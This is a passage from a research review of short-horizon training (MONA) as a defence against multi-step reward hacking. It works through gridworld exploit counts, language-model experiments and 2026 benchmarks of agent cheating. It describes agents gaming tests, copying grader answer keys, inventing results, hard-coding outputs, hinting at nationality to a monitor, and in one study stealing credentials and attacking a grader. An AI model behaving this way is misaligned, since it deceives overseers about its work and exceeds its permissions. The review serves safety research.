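Now suppose that after the setup move, option A also makes an undeserved reward of 1 available at step 3. A is now worth 1.5 at step 2, while B is still worth 0.6, so the agent switches to A. The setup move gets credit for the 0.5 that A earns at step 2, which is more than 0.3, so training favours the setup move. The reward of 1 comes two steps after the setup move, outside the horizon, but the agent would not have learned the setup move without that reward.

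This effect is much weaker than direct optimization. The setup move still gets credit only for the 0.5, so a payoff of a million would have had no more influence than a payoff of 1. The example also needed the competing reward of 0.6 from option B. Without it, the agent would have chosen A even if there were no exploit, so the setup would have been attractive either way. Both points support the expectation of Farquhar and colleagues that the coupling is the more benign of the two. Still, while there is no room for such effects at k = 1, there is more as k grows, because a longer window contains more later actions that can respond to what lies beyond it.

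### Approval that rewards the exploit

Overseer approval is meant to account for effects beyond the optimization horizon, so it can reward an agent for the later payoff that the horizon excludes. Richard Ngo made this argument in a 2020 post against myopic training, and Filan raised it with Lindner. In Ngo's example, as Filan retells it, an AI system is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. The imagined book turns into propaganda for AI, but the overseer likes it anyway, either because the propaganda works or because the book would sell well. The overseer therefore approves of the first paragraph, and an agent trained with k = 1 is rewarded for the first step of a long manipulation.

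In the terms used so far, suppose the overseer's forecast includes a share φ of the undeserved payoff G and counts it as a real benefit. The setup then earns φG in approval immediately, and training favours it at any horizon if

$$\varphi G > c$$

An overseer who doesn't foresee an exploit's payoff adds no reward for it, and one who foresees the payoff and understands where it comes from will disapprove. Filan observes that the problem arises when the overseer can tell that a plan will lead to high reward but can't tell that the reward is undeserved.

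Lindner accepts that a manipulative policy could be optimal under myopic training, but thinks training is unlikely to reach it. Training changes a model gradually, so the outcome depends on whether small changes towards manipulation earn more approval. He thinks Ngo's argument starts from a model that already plans far ahead and works against its overseers.

Filan replied with an admittedly unrealistic story in which the small changes are rewarded. An AI system that designs chemicals happens to produce one that is mildly toxic to the brain and makes people feel good. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling pleasantly woozy and giving a thumbs up, and so gives a thumbs up now. A slightly stronger version would earn slightly more approval, and so on. Lindner did not object to the story on its own terms. He said the future outcome was influencing the approval, and that the question was how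 often the locally rewarded step would also be a step towards an exploit.

He believes overseers will rarely predict an outcome well but miss the bad path to it. Filan's better example is an agent that hands its task to a company or a computer program. An overseer may be confident that the company will meet its target but unable to see how. Lindner agreed that approving such a plan gives the reward for the outcome in advance, and said he had no general way to design approval to avoid this.

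Farquhar and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in the loan task. They had a frozen model read each rewritten application and decide on the loan, then used the score of that decision as the approval for the rewriting step, in place of a judgement of the text. The agent had a one-step horizon and received no credit for its own later decisions, but it learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the text, and the frozen model picked up the hints. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the results changed.

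This trial was automatic, so it confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often a careful human overseer who never sees the outcome would make the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues expect that a prediction market could lead an overseer to make it. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the text without knowing why the price had gone up.

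### Habits carried over from shorter exploits

A model can also carry out a long exploit that its training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a character of its own may pursue exploits that RL doesn't directly encourage. A short horizon doesn't prevent a model from learning single-step exploits, and learning them could be one source of such a character.

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported evidence for this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Models that learned to exploit their reward in the company's own training environments became emergently misaligned, meaning that their bad behaviour spread beyond the tasks where they learned it. This summary of the finding comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute by Golechha,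 Black and Bloom.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a milder result. Its model learned exploits in particular contexts and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but its behaviour generalized very little beyond seeking reward where it was fairly easy to get. This model was trained with RL alone, whereas the Anthropic researchers also fine-tuned theirs on synthetic documents, which may explain part of the difference.

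*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is especially relevant to short horizons because the exploits in its training data were simple. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming answers that modified or skipped the tests, or hardcoded the expected results. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, the same as the baseline, but an internal feature they associate with a "toxic persona" became more active. A version of o3-mini that had learned to reward hack also sabotaged oversight more often. A developer who looked only at the main evaluation would have missed both changes.

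In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that exploits in training can lead to long ones elsewhere. They trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable, then placed it in simulated cybersecurity tasks. In one simulation, the model attacked its package manager, stole credentials, moved through the computer cluster, and tried to fetch the answer key through the website Hugging Face and to take over the grader. The version from before this training never made unauthorized attacks. In evaluations without a clear grader or an opportunity to gain reward by misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned.

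None of these studies set out to vary the optimization horizon, so they don't show whether a model trained with k = 1 would behave the same way. Qi and colleagues' results suggest it might not. They describe their model as seeking reward within the current episode, and they found no evidence that it pursued reward beyond that. If models learn to seek reward over the span for which training credits them, a model trained with k = 1 would seek only a high score on the current step and would have no reason to set up a later exploit.

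But this is hard to rely on, because approval rewards actions that look useful for the whole task. A model that optimizes for approval of the current step and one that optimizes for a high final score may therefore act identically throughout training. They would differ only when a long exploit became available, and the second model could carry it out using planning ability from pretraining.

Short-horizon training can remove such a habit if the setup occurs during training and the overseer scores it lower. Farquhar and colleagues found that a gridworld agent could unlearn an exploit it started with. Correction is slow for rare behaviour, though, because the average update is proportional to p(1−p)c, where p is the probability of the setup. The correction for a setup the model chooses 1% of the time is about a ninth as large as for one it chooses 90% of the time. A setup that becomes possible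 only after training gets no correction.

Single-step exploits therefore matter even to a developer who mainly worries about long ones. Qi and colleagues recommend searching training environments for exploits before using them and monitoring what models do in them. Because some exploits will still get through, they also recommend inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly permits an exploit so that using it doesn't teach the model a general habit of cheating.

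## At what horizon did exploits appear in gridworld experiments?

The language-model tasks of Farquhar and colleagues have only two steps per episode, so the horizon can be 1 or 2. To study longer horizons, they used Camera Dropbox, the gridworld whose rewards appeared in the earlier example. They varied the horizon from 1 to 50 in episodes of up to 50 steps.

### The board and the exploit

The game follows a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. The board is a 4×4 grid with a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera to the right of the bottom row points along that row towards the hole. The agent moves one cell per step and pushes boxes by walking into them. As before, each box in the hole gives a reward of 1, each step gives a reward of −0.01, and the episode ends once the camera detects a box falling in.

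A box anywhere in the bottom row blocks the camera's view of the hole, so an agent that first puts a box there can deliver both boxes. A second score, which the agent never receives, gives 1 for the first box delivered and −1 for every further one.

The two boxes never start on the edge of the board. Only four cells are off the edge, which leaves six ways to place the boxes. Here is one of them, with the agent (A), the boxes (1 and 2) and the hole (H):

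```
.  .  .  .
.  .  A  .
.  1  2  .
H  .  .  .   < camera
```

From here the agent can deliver one box honestly in five steps. It can push box 2 down into the bottom row, walk around to its right side and push it left twice. A route that uses box 1 also takes five steps. The quickest exploit takes 11:

- At step 1, the agent pushes box 2 down into the bottom row, where it blocks the camera.
- In steps 2 to 5, it pushes box 1 to the left edge, walks around it and pushes it down into the hole.
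- In steps 6 to 11, it walks back to the right side of box 2 and pushes that box into the hole too.

Without approval, an honest route earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the exploit earns 2 − 0.11 = 1.89. An agent with a horizon k below 5 has no reason to go near a box, because no delivery falls within that horizon. When k is 11 or more, the exploit's first move gets the most credit.

Not every horizon from 5 to 10 is safe, because the window moves with the agent. The honest route for box 2 also blocks the camera until the box falls in. After four steps on this route, box 2 is next to the hole, and the agent is one push from finishing and nine steps from having delivered both boxes. An agent with k = 9 compares 0.99 for finishing with 1.91 for the exploit, so it leaves box 2 where it is and goes back for box 1. With k = 10, it switches to the exploit right after the first push.

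Whether this happens depends on which of the two equally rewarded honest routes the agent takes. From this position, only horizons from 5 to 8 are safe on both routes. Farquhar and colleagues warn about this accidental setup, which arises here without any change to the game. It makes the exploit possible at a horizon two steps shorter than the exploit's full length suggests.

The limits depend on where the agent starts. If it starts one cell higher, for example, both the honest route and the exploit take one step longer.

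### Setting the horizon with value iteration

In the main gridworld experiments, Farquhar and colleagues compute the agent's behaviour rather than having it learn by trial and error. They use value iteration, described earlier, which builds the values for each horizon from those for the next shorter one.

Each update carries a reward back one step. In the position above, the reward for the exploit's second box does not affect the first move until the eleventh update. Stopping after M updates gives a horizon of exactly M, and the agent then picks the move with the highest value at every step.

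Value iteration evaluates every possible move, so it finds exploits that a learning agent might miss. If an exploit earns the most reward within the horizon, the agent will carry it out. The experiment therefore measures the incentive to exploit, unaffected by chance in exploration.

### Three outcomes as the horizon grows

For each horizon, Farquhar and colleagues plot how often the agent fails the task, behaves as intended or exploits the camera. To calculate approval, they first compute a policy that is optimal for the second score, which punishes extra boxes. The approval for a move is the future reward this policy would collect after it.

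The definition of this approval doesn't include the camera, but the approval still discourages the exploit slightly. In the position above, suppose the agent has pushed box 2 down. The well-behaved policy would walk around box 2 and deliver it. If the agent pushes box 1 to the left instead, the well-behaved policy needs two more steps in total to finish, so the move lowers the agent's approval by 0.02, which is enough to deter an agent with k = 1.

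With this perfect approval, the one-step agent doesn't learn the exploit. As the horizon grows, the agent first learns the exploit from the starting positions where it takes the fewest steps. In the interview with Filan (2025), Lindner describes this as a phase transition that begins in some starting states and eventually covers all of them.

The researchers then added random noise to the approval. With noisier approval, the agent needs a longer horizon to perform well. A one-step agent depends entirely on the approval to find its way to a box, while an agent with a longer horizon can also take into account the reward for delivering the box. Even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues found horizons at which the agent performed well and never exploited the camera.

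The boundaries appear as curves, without numbers in the text. Lindner told Filan that with noisy approval "something like five to 15" steps works, but he didn't tie this range to a particular level of noise. He explained that the range narrows as noise increases because the number of steps the exploit needs hardly changes, while the agent needs more steps to make up for bad advice, so the lower limit rises towards the upper one.

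Lindner was surprised by how little the noise hurt. Part of the reason may be that the noise was random, whereas people's mistakes, as Filan pointed out, have a structure. Lindner agreed that random errors are fairly benign because they are unlikely to add up to a subtle exploit. He even expected approval based on a random policy to be fine in many environments. An overseer who consistently favours moves that happen to prepare an exploit would be a bigger problem, but the experiment doesn't include one.

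### Removing the approval

When Farquhar and colleagues removed the approval in another test, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, as the hand-counted position would suggest.

More surprisingly, agents without approval avoided the exploit better than agents with very noisy approval (a standard deviation of 0.9). If the errors for different situations are independent, noise of this size reverses a difference of 0.02 about 49% of the time, so the approval barely favors honest moves. The noise can also lead the agent into situations where a box already blocks the camera and the rest of the exploit fits into a shorter horizon. An agent without approval has no such reason to go there.

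This result qualifies Lindner's explanation. Noise mainly raises the lower limit, but enough noise also makes the exploit more likely than it would be without approval. A developer whose overseer is very unreliable could be safer using a slightly longer horizon without approval, provided the honest task is short enough to fit.

### Larger boards and harder exploits

Farquhar and colleagues changed the length of the exploit in two ways, first by making the board larger. The agent then had to walk further to deliver one box, and further still to block the camera and deliver two. Both the intended behaviour and the exploit therefore needed a longer horizon, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

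A horizon that is safe on one board can be long enough to allow the exploit on a smaller board and too short to solve the task on a larger one. Because the horizon at which the exploit appears and the horizon needed to solve the task both grow with board size, the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer exploit from that of a longer task.

The second change varies the length of the exploit without changing the task of delivering a single box honestly. It puts four boxes on the board instead of two and makes them partly see-through, so that blocking the camera takes one, two or three boxes, depending on the version. Each additional blocking box makes the exploit longer, because the agent has to fetch it and push it into place before the first unseen delivery.

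The more boxes it took to block the camera, the longer the horizon could be without the agent learning the exploit. This is the most direct evidence for the argument about horizons, because the researchers lengthened the setup without changing the intended task. Extra boxes should raise the horizon at which the exploit appears only if what matters is whether the exploit's payoff falls within the horizon. If long-horizon agents found the exploit only because they are more capable in general, the extra boxes should have made little difference.

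The exploit can also earn less when blocking the camera takes more boxes. If one box is enough, the agent can deliver the other three unseen and then push in the blocking box, for a total of four. If it takes two, at least two must stay in place during every unseen delivery, so the agent can deliver at most two boxes unseen and one more in view of the camera, for a total of three. If it takes three, the total is at most two. The longest exploit therefore also earns the least, which could be another reason for the agent to avoid it.

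However, this is unlikely to explain the result. The penalty per step is only 0.01, so one extra box makes up for as many as 100 extra steps, twice as many as an episode has. Once the second box falls within the horizon, the agent has a reason to go for it even if no further reward follows. The researchers also tracked how often the agent delivered more than two boxes, which they consider a more severe exploit. Its reward comes later than that of the two-box exploit, so an agent can learn the two-box exploit at a horizon that is still too short for the more severe one.

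In most environments, an agent must give up more reward to set up an exploit than it does in Camera Dropbox, so the size of the payoff matters as well as the delay. Payoff size matters so little in Camera Dropbox that the environment tests the effect of delay almost in isolation.

Farquhar and colleagues also take the result to mean that the more actions an exploit needs, the more actions each step can safely contain. They add that in practice nobody knows how complex the exploit is, so the designer has to make a conservative estimate.

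### Agents that learn by trial and error

Value iteration requires listing every possible situation, which is impossible for a language model. Farquhar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that trains a neural network from experience. They used perfect approval and ran ten trials each of ordinary RL and MONA. Ordinary RL learned to block the camera, while MONA learned to deliver a single box.

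The exact rates come from *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which the independent researcher Nathan Heath published in March 2026. He took them from data Farquhar and colleagues released and didn't repeat the full training runs. At the end of training, the ordinary agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent exploited it in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

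These runs compare a horizon of one step with the whole episode. They confirm that the effect also occurs in an agent that learns from experience, but they don't show at which horizon between 1 and 50 such an agent would start to exploit the camera. That horizon could be longer than with value iteration, because PPO has to come across the exploit before it can reinforce it.

A further PPO experiment tested whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the exploit. Approval draws an agent towards honest routes early in training, so it may never try anything else. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started from a policy that always exploited the camera. Under MONA, the agent unlearned the exploit and learned to deliver one box, in about as many training steps as training from scratch took. They plot the best of three trials but report that all three looked similar.

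Since this agent had already found the exploit, a lack of exploration can't explain why it stopped using it, so the incentive must have changed its behaviour. But the test used the most favourable conditions: a horizon of one step and perfect approval that scores the honest move higher every time. The correction would be less reliable with noisy approval.

### Learned approval and short training runs

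Perfect approval requires a policy that already solves the task as intended, which a developer wouldn't normally have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath tried to replace it with approval learned from examples. He trained two simple classifiers on recorded moves, one to predict how likely a move is to come from an episode with the intended behaviour, and the other to predict how likely it is to come from an exploit. The agent's reward is the first probability minus the second.

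He tested horizons of 1 and 4, and the exploit did not reappear strongly with any version of learned approval. The table compares his best run, which had a horizon of 1, with the released results.

| Training | Training steps | Exploit | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | about 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

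The agent with learned approval mostly failed to deliver any box. Its average score was −0.363, not far above the −0.50 that an agent gets for wandering for 50 steps. If all the failed episodes ran to the end, the successful ones took about 35 steps on average, although five or six can be enough. An agent that takes this long to deliver one box is not capable enough to deliver two behind a blocked camera.

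Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, or about 15 to 61 full-length episodes of 50 steps. The exploit from the hand-counted position needs 11 moves in the right order, which an agent picking randomly among four directions would make about once in four million attempts. There are other ways to exploit the camera, and an agent gets several chances per episode, but a few dozen episodes still give it little opportunity to find an exploit and learn to repeat it.

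The zero rate at k = 4 is therefore weak evidence that this horizon is safe. A test of that would first have to show that ordinary RL learns the exploit within the same number of steps. The 91.5% figure comes from runs more than 300 times as long, so it can't serve as that comparison. Most configurations also ran only once, and Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit anything.

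The learned reward is also a problem because one of the two classifiers learns from examples of the exploit, and the reward penalizes moves that resemble it. If a longer run also showed no exploits at k = 4, that could be because the overseer recognizes the exploit rather than because the horizon excludes it. MONA is meant for exploits the overseer can't recognize. A better test would give the overseer no examples of the exploit, train for about a million steps and compare several horizons. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* lists longer runs and a systematic comparison of horizons as future work.

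### A long horizon without the exploit

In an experiment that Farquhar and colleagues report only in an appendix, a longer horizon made the exploit worthwhile, but the agents still didn't settle on it. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each item had a set value to each agent, and the winner earned its own value minus the price. In every episode, each agent had the higher value in exactly half of the auctions.

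MONA trained the agents on the reward from one auction at a time, and they learned to bid up to their limits. Ordinary RL trained them on the reward from the whole series, and the researchers expected these agents to collude by letting the one with the higher limit win each auction for a penny.

Some agents hinted at their limits in their messages, and some signalled a high or low limit through the size of their first bid. Their rewards rose sharply when they cooperated, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the learning setup prevented lasting cooperation, because two agents were changing at once and the episodes were much longer than in their other tasks.

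If the experimenters had tested only the long horizon, they might have concluded that it was safe. The payoff was within reach of training, and the agents found it, but they didn't learn to collude reliably. A better algorithm or a longer run could lead them to do so at the same horizon. Value iteration avoids this uncertainty in Camera Dropbox because it calculates the best behaviour directly.

### What one known exploit can tell a designer

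The researchers could mark a region of the plot as unsafe because they had built the exploit themselves. A developer trying several horizons on a real task may have only the observed reward to go by. In the hand-counted position, this reward would stay at 0.95 from k = 5 to k = 8 and reach 1.89 at k = 11. A developer who didn't know about the camera would probably mistake the jump for a breakthrough and choose the longer horizon.

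Camera Dropbox is useful for testing how the limits on the horizon change. In this gridworld, a longer setup allows a longer horizon, worse approval requires a longer one, and the two limits can get close to each other. Lindner told Filan that the team had learned a surprising amount from the gridworld, and that studying the same questions with language models would have taken months longer.

The numbers don't carry over to other tasks. A step in Camera Dropbox is a move to the next cell, while a step for a language model can be a whole program. The gap between the honest task and the exploit also comes from the environment's design, because blocking the camera only helps an agent that then delivers a second box. A real environment can contain many exploits, and if even one took fewer steps than the honest task, any horizon long enough for the task would also allow that exploit.

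## How many steps do the exploits of language model agents take?

In a gridworld, anyone can count the moves of an exploit by hand. For language models, the clearest counts come from the two tasks of Farquhar and colleagues, because every episode has exactly two steps. The experiments, from 2025, used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model that newer ones have since overtaken. In 2026, other researchers recorded cheating and attempted cheating by much stronger agents on tasks that can take hours. Their figures are larger, but the researchers measured length in different units and usually included more than the exploit itself.

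### Two steps to a trivial program

For the test-writing task, Farquhar and colleagues ran ordinary RL and MONA ten times each with different random seeds. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the tests. It was prompted to give each test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 points if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. A set's score was the average over its tests, so ten copies of one correct test would get full marks.

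The exploit developed gradually. After 300 to 400 training steps (updates to the model, not actions in an episode), both methods had improved the models' programming, but the model trained with ordinary RL already wrote narrower tests than the MONA model. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of every word, the ordinary RL model tested only single words and empty inputs, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

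Under ordinary RL, the exploit of writing ten identical tests was strong after about 500 training steps. The model later settled on programs that return a constant. It scored well on its own tests but badly on a held-out set of good tests. The MONA model didn't learn the exploit, and it scored lower on its own tests but better on the held-out set.

Farquhar and colleagues think a penalty on long programs strengthened the exploit. The penalty is 0.002 points per character, so a program that returns a list unchanged instead of sorting it is eight characters shorter and loses 0.016 fewer points.

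The penalty matters more for the single-step exploit in this task, which is to hard-code the expected outputs. Suppose an honest program passes six of ten varied tests. Hard-coding all ten outputs gains 0.4 points, which is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 200 characters, or about 20 per test. Under ordinary RL, the model can avoid this limit by writing ten identical tests in the first step, because a single constant then passes them all. A penalty that discourages the single-step exploit therefore makes the two-step exploit more attractive by comparison. With k = 1, the first step gets no credit for the shorter program, so the penalty can't have this effect.

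Hard-coding is still possible under MONA, so the shortest exploit in this environment has a required horizon of 1, while the exploit with trivial tests has a required horizon of 2. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step exploits are often easier to detect, as long as the designer keeps each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

### Hints in a loan summary

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues trained with five random seeds per method. In the data, the correct answer is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The model earns 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Without nationality, it can do no better than follow the applicant's cash flow, which is right 70% of the time:

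$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

An average reward clearly above 0.4 is therefore a sign that information about nationality has influenced the decision. Models trained with ordinary RL averaged more than 0.4, while MONA models ended up at roughly 0.4. The monitor detected nothing in either case, and its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1.

The limit is useful because a person reading the summaries could easily miss the exploit. In one example, a teacher earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. The summary describes this as a very low debt-to-income ratio when the teacher is Welsh, but as leaving very little disposable income when the same teacher is English. Late in training, the model sometimes made a fairly good application look worse by pointing out that it included no credit history, although no application in the dataset includes one.

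To check that the hints affected the decisions, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer that counted as correct. Reward fell sharply for the models trained with ordinary RL but hardly changed for the MONA models.

### Does the exploit need both steps?

The model gives the hint in the first step and collects the reward in the second. But it may not have to learn anything new in the second step, because an untrained model might also reject an applicant whose summary sounds doubtful. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and let it make the decisions. If the trained model earns an average reward of R and the frozen model earns R_f from the same summaries, they calculate

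$$\frac{R - R_f}{R}$$

and call the result the learned decision advantage. At 0, the frozen model does just as well as the trained one. At 0.5, half of the reward depends on what the trained model has learned about making the decision.

Under ordinary RL, this value started low and gradually rose. Training first found hints that also worked on the frozen model, so the exploit needed little coordination between the two steps. Later it found a better exploit, with the two steps adapted to each other. The trained model got better at working out the nationality from its own summaries, while the frozen model's performance fell somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues describe the early version as a single-step exploit and the later one as a multi-step exploit.

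The MONA models also had a learned decision advantage of about 0.5, even though they didn't use nationality. With a reward of 0.4 for the trained model, a value of 0.5 means the frozen model earned about 0.2. The MONA models wrote neutral summaries and learned in the second step to make good decisions from them. A high value therefore shows only that a model learned something useful in the second step. The test with changed nationalities is needed to show that what it learned was an exploit.

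The early version needs only one unusual action, but the reward for that action arrives a step later, so it requires a horizon of 2, the same as the coordinated version. Calling it single-step is therefore also misleading for choosing a horizon. The horizon has to cover the time until the reward arrives, even if the actions in between are ordinary.

The exploit came back when the researchers used a frozen model's decision score as approval for the summary, because the reward for a good hint then arrived in the first step. This lowered the required horizon from 2 to 1.

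### Short exploits with tools

Agents that use tools can often cheat in very few steps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks where an agent uses files, Python and a command line. The environment responds to each tool call, so each call is one step as defined in *MONA*.

In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries and list their identifiers. The honest solution takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 instead looked through the task folder, found the grader's answer file, and copied the answers. This took two tool calls, and the grader marked the answer as correct.

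In another task, the agent has to build a machine-learning model in five stages and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions and worked out that the program never loads the model. The agent then submitted invented accuracy figures and an empty model file. The submission passed the automatic checks, and only a recalculation on hidden data exposed it. This exploit also needs only a few actions.

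Thaman also links tasks into chains of two to seven, in which later tasks need files from earlier ones. The most common exploit in these chains is to skip work, for example by making up one of the intermediate files. But a longer chain doesn't necessarily mean a longer exploit. An agent can make up a file in the first task of a chain of two or in the sixth task of a chain of seven, and in both cases the next task uses it.

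### Attempts that took dozens of steps

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) gave agents 20 much larger jobs, such as rewriting Kubernetes, which runs software across many computers, in another programming language. The agents had two to ten hours per job. The researchers tested 13 combinations of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and keeps track of its work. Each combination tried every job five times, for 1,300 runs in total.

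Desai and colleagues used a language model to help review every run for signs of cheating. In 13.8% of runs the agent took at least one action that looked like part of an exploit, and in 10.2% (132 runs) it submitted work that deliberately bypassed the checks. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, and none earned any reward. The review could miss exploits that left no trace, so the researchers treat these rates as lower bounds.

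Several attempted exploits took 30 to 40 steps or more. Attempted exploits still used only 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs on the same job, so an agent has a reason to cheat even when cheating takes dozens of steps.

None of the attempts earned reward, so they aren't reward exploits in the strict sense. They show how long an agent will keep working on a bypass, but a successful bypass might have needed more steps or a completely different approach. Before release, the benchmark's developers used adversarial agents to look for exploits and fixed 12 that the agents found. This probably removed some of the shortest exploits, so attempts on a less carefully prepared benchmark might be shorter.

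The exploit lengths also mostly reflect how two models cheat, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 96 of the 132 submitted bypasses. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one bypass in 200 runs.

Desai and colleagues describe three runs in which the agent started honestly and then changed its plan:

- On the Kubernetes job, the agent decided after about 25 steps that the honest work was infeasible and began to interfere with the tests.
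- On a job to build a compiler, the agent gave up on the remaining language features at about step 513 and wrote code that produced the expected outputs of the visible tests.
- On a job to extend an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers, the agent did a substantial amount of honest work. At step 1,505 it decided to replace the missing part with a checker based on the test answers.

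If we count from the first step, the third exploit is about 60 times as long as the first, but most of this difference comes from what the agents did before they started to cheat. The honest work on the interpreter contributed to the score the agent was trying to get, since every test had to pass. But this work would have been useful without the exploit too, so training with a short horizon and reasonable approval would still encourage it.

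Some cases last for days. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably attacked the website Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026, during a cybersecurity test. That August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### Larger tasks and larger gaps

Researchers can also look for longer exploits by studying larger tasks. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents write 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents can see one set of tests, which check each feature separately. A hidden set checks whether the features work together, as the written specification requires. The researchers measure reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

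The size of each task is the number of lines in its reference solution. For tasks under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was 21 percentage points. For tasks above 25,000 lines it was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size accounts for only a small part of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21).

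These figures don't show that exploits in larger tasks take more steps. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap came from incomplete programs. In one case, an agent built a database in which each type of query worked separately. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts didn't share the information that combined queries needed. The agent earned an undeserved score, but it didn't take any step to set up a later exploit.

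One of the deliberate exploits took only a few steps, even though the task was large. An agent that had to write a compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" only looked up the answers in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The exploit has to collect the outputs before storing them, but it wouldn't need more stages if the honest compiler were larger. More tests would only require a larger table.

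In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an outer program repeatedly asked a coding agent to improve the work so far, in this case favoring the version with the best visible score. Each request counted as one search step, but the agent could spend ten minutes on it, or twenty for compilers, and make many tool calls. The gap didn't reliably shrink with more search steps, and the worst gaps often grew. This shows that agents don't simply correct such problems when given more time, but it doesn't show how many actions they take between setting up an exploit and being rewarded for it.

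### Thousands of exploits without a length

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) built the largest collection of recorded exploits, *Terminal Wrench*, which would be a natural place to look for typical lengths. They started from 1,860 command-line tasks in five public benchmarks and told three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to look for ways to pass the checks without solving the task as intended. After two rounds of trials, they had confirmed exploits in 331 tasks and collected 3,632 runs that contained one. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) gives the same number of runs but counts 323 environments.

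Unlike the attempts Desai and colleagues recorded, these exploits succeeded. The paper doesn't report how many actions they took, but it sorts them by strategy, which gives a rough idea of their length. A run can belong to several groups. About 62% of the runs contain a program that passes the tests without doing any real work, and about 29% contain made-up outputs. An agent that already knows what the tests check can do either by writing a single file. In about 15% of runs, the agent read the checking program or an answer key, which normally takes at least one action before the agent can use what it found. In about 12%, it replaced system tools or standard software, which helped it only once the checks used them.

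The dataset includes a full record of each run, so researchers could count the steps in each exploit and compare them with honest solutions to the same tasks. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explains that the honest baseline runs come from agents that succeeded without any instruction to cheat. The comparison would be imperfect because the other agents were told to look for an exploit from the start. Without that instruction, an agent might spend hundreds of steps on honest work before cheating, as in the compiler job described above. The baseline also leaves out failed honest attempts, which might be longer.

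### Why the counts can't be compared directly

The table shows what each source measures.

| Source | Unit | Reported length or size | Was there a payoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, both tasks | turns | 2 | yes |
| Thaman, log task | tool calls | 2, against about 8 for honest work | yes |
| Desai and colleagues | steps in a run | 30 to 40 or more for several attempts | no |
| Desai and colleagues | tokens | 0.05 to 0.45 times honest runs | no |
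| Zhao and colleagues | lines in a reference solution | 1,500 to 110,000 for the whole task | yes, on visible tests |
| Bercovich and colleagues | none | none | yes |

Even units that look similar, such as turns and tool calls, can differ in size. A turn in the test-writing task is a complete answer of up to 4,096 tokens, while a tool call may be a single short command. The step count also depends on how an agent groups its work, since it could write ten files in ten steps with separate commands or in one step with a script.

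Token counts depend even more on the scaffold. In Desai and colleagues' runs, the models wrote about 0.5% of the tokens counted. Most of the rest was earlier text that the scaffold resent with each request. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run with one scaffold and 4.8 million with another.

Sending old text again also means that a token ratio can't serve as a step ratio. Suppose every step adds m tokens to the record and the scaffold sends the entire record each time. A run of n steps then uses

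$$m(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{m\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens, which grows roughly with the square of n. Under this assumption, an attempt that uses 0.05 times the tokens of an honest run takes about 0.22 times as many steps, and one that uses 0.45 times the tokens takes about 0.67 times as many. The true ratios will differ, since some steps add much more text than others and some scaffolds shorten the record when it gets too long. But exploits could save far fewer steps than the token figures suggest.

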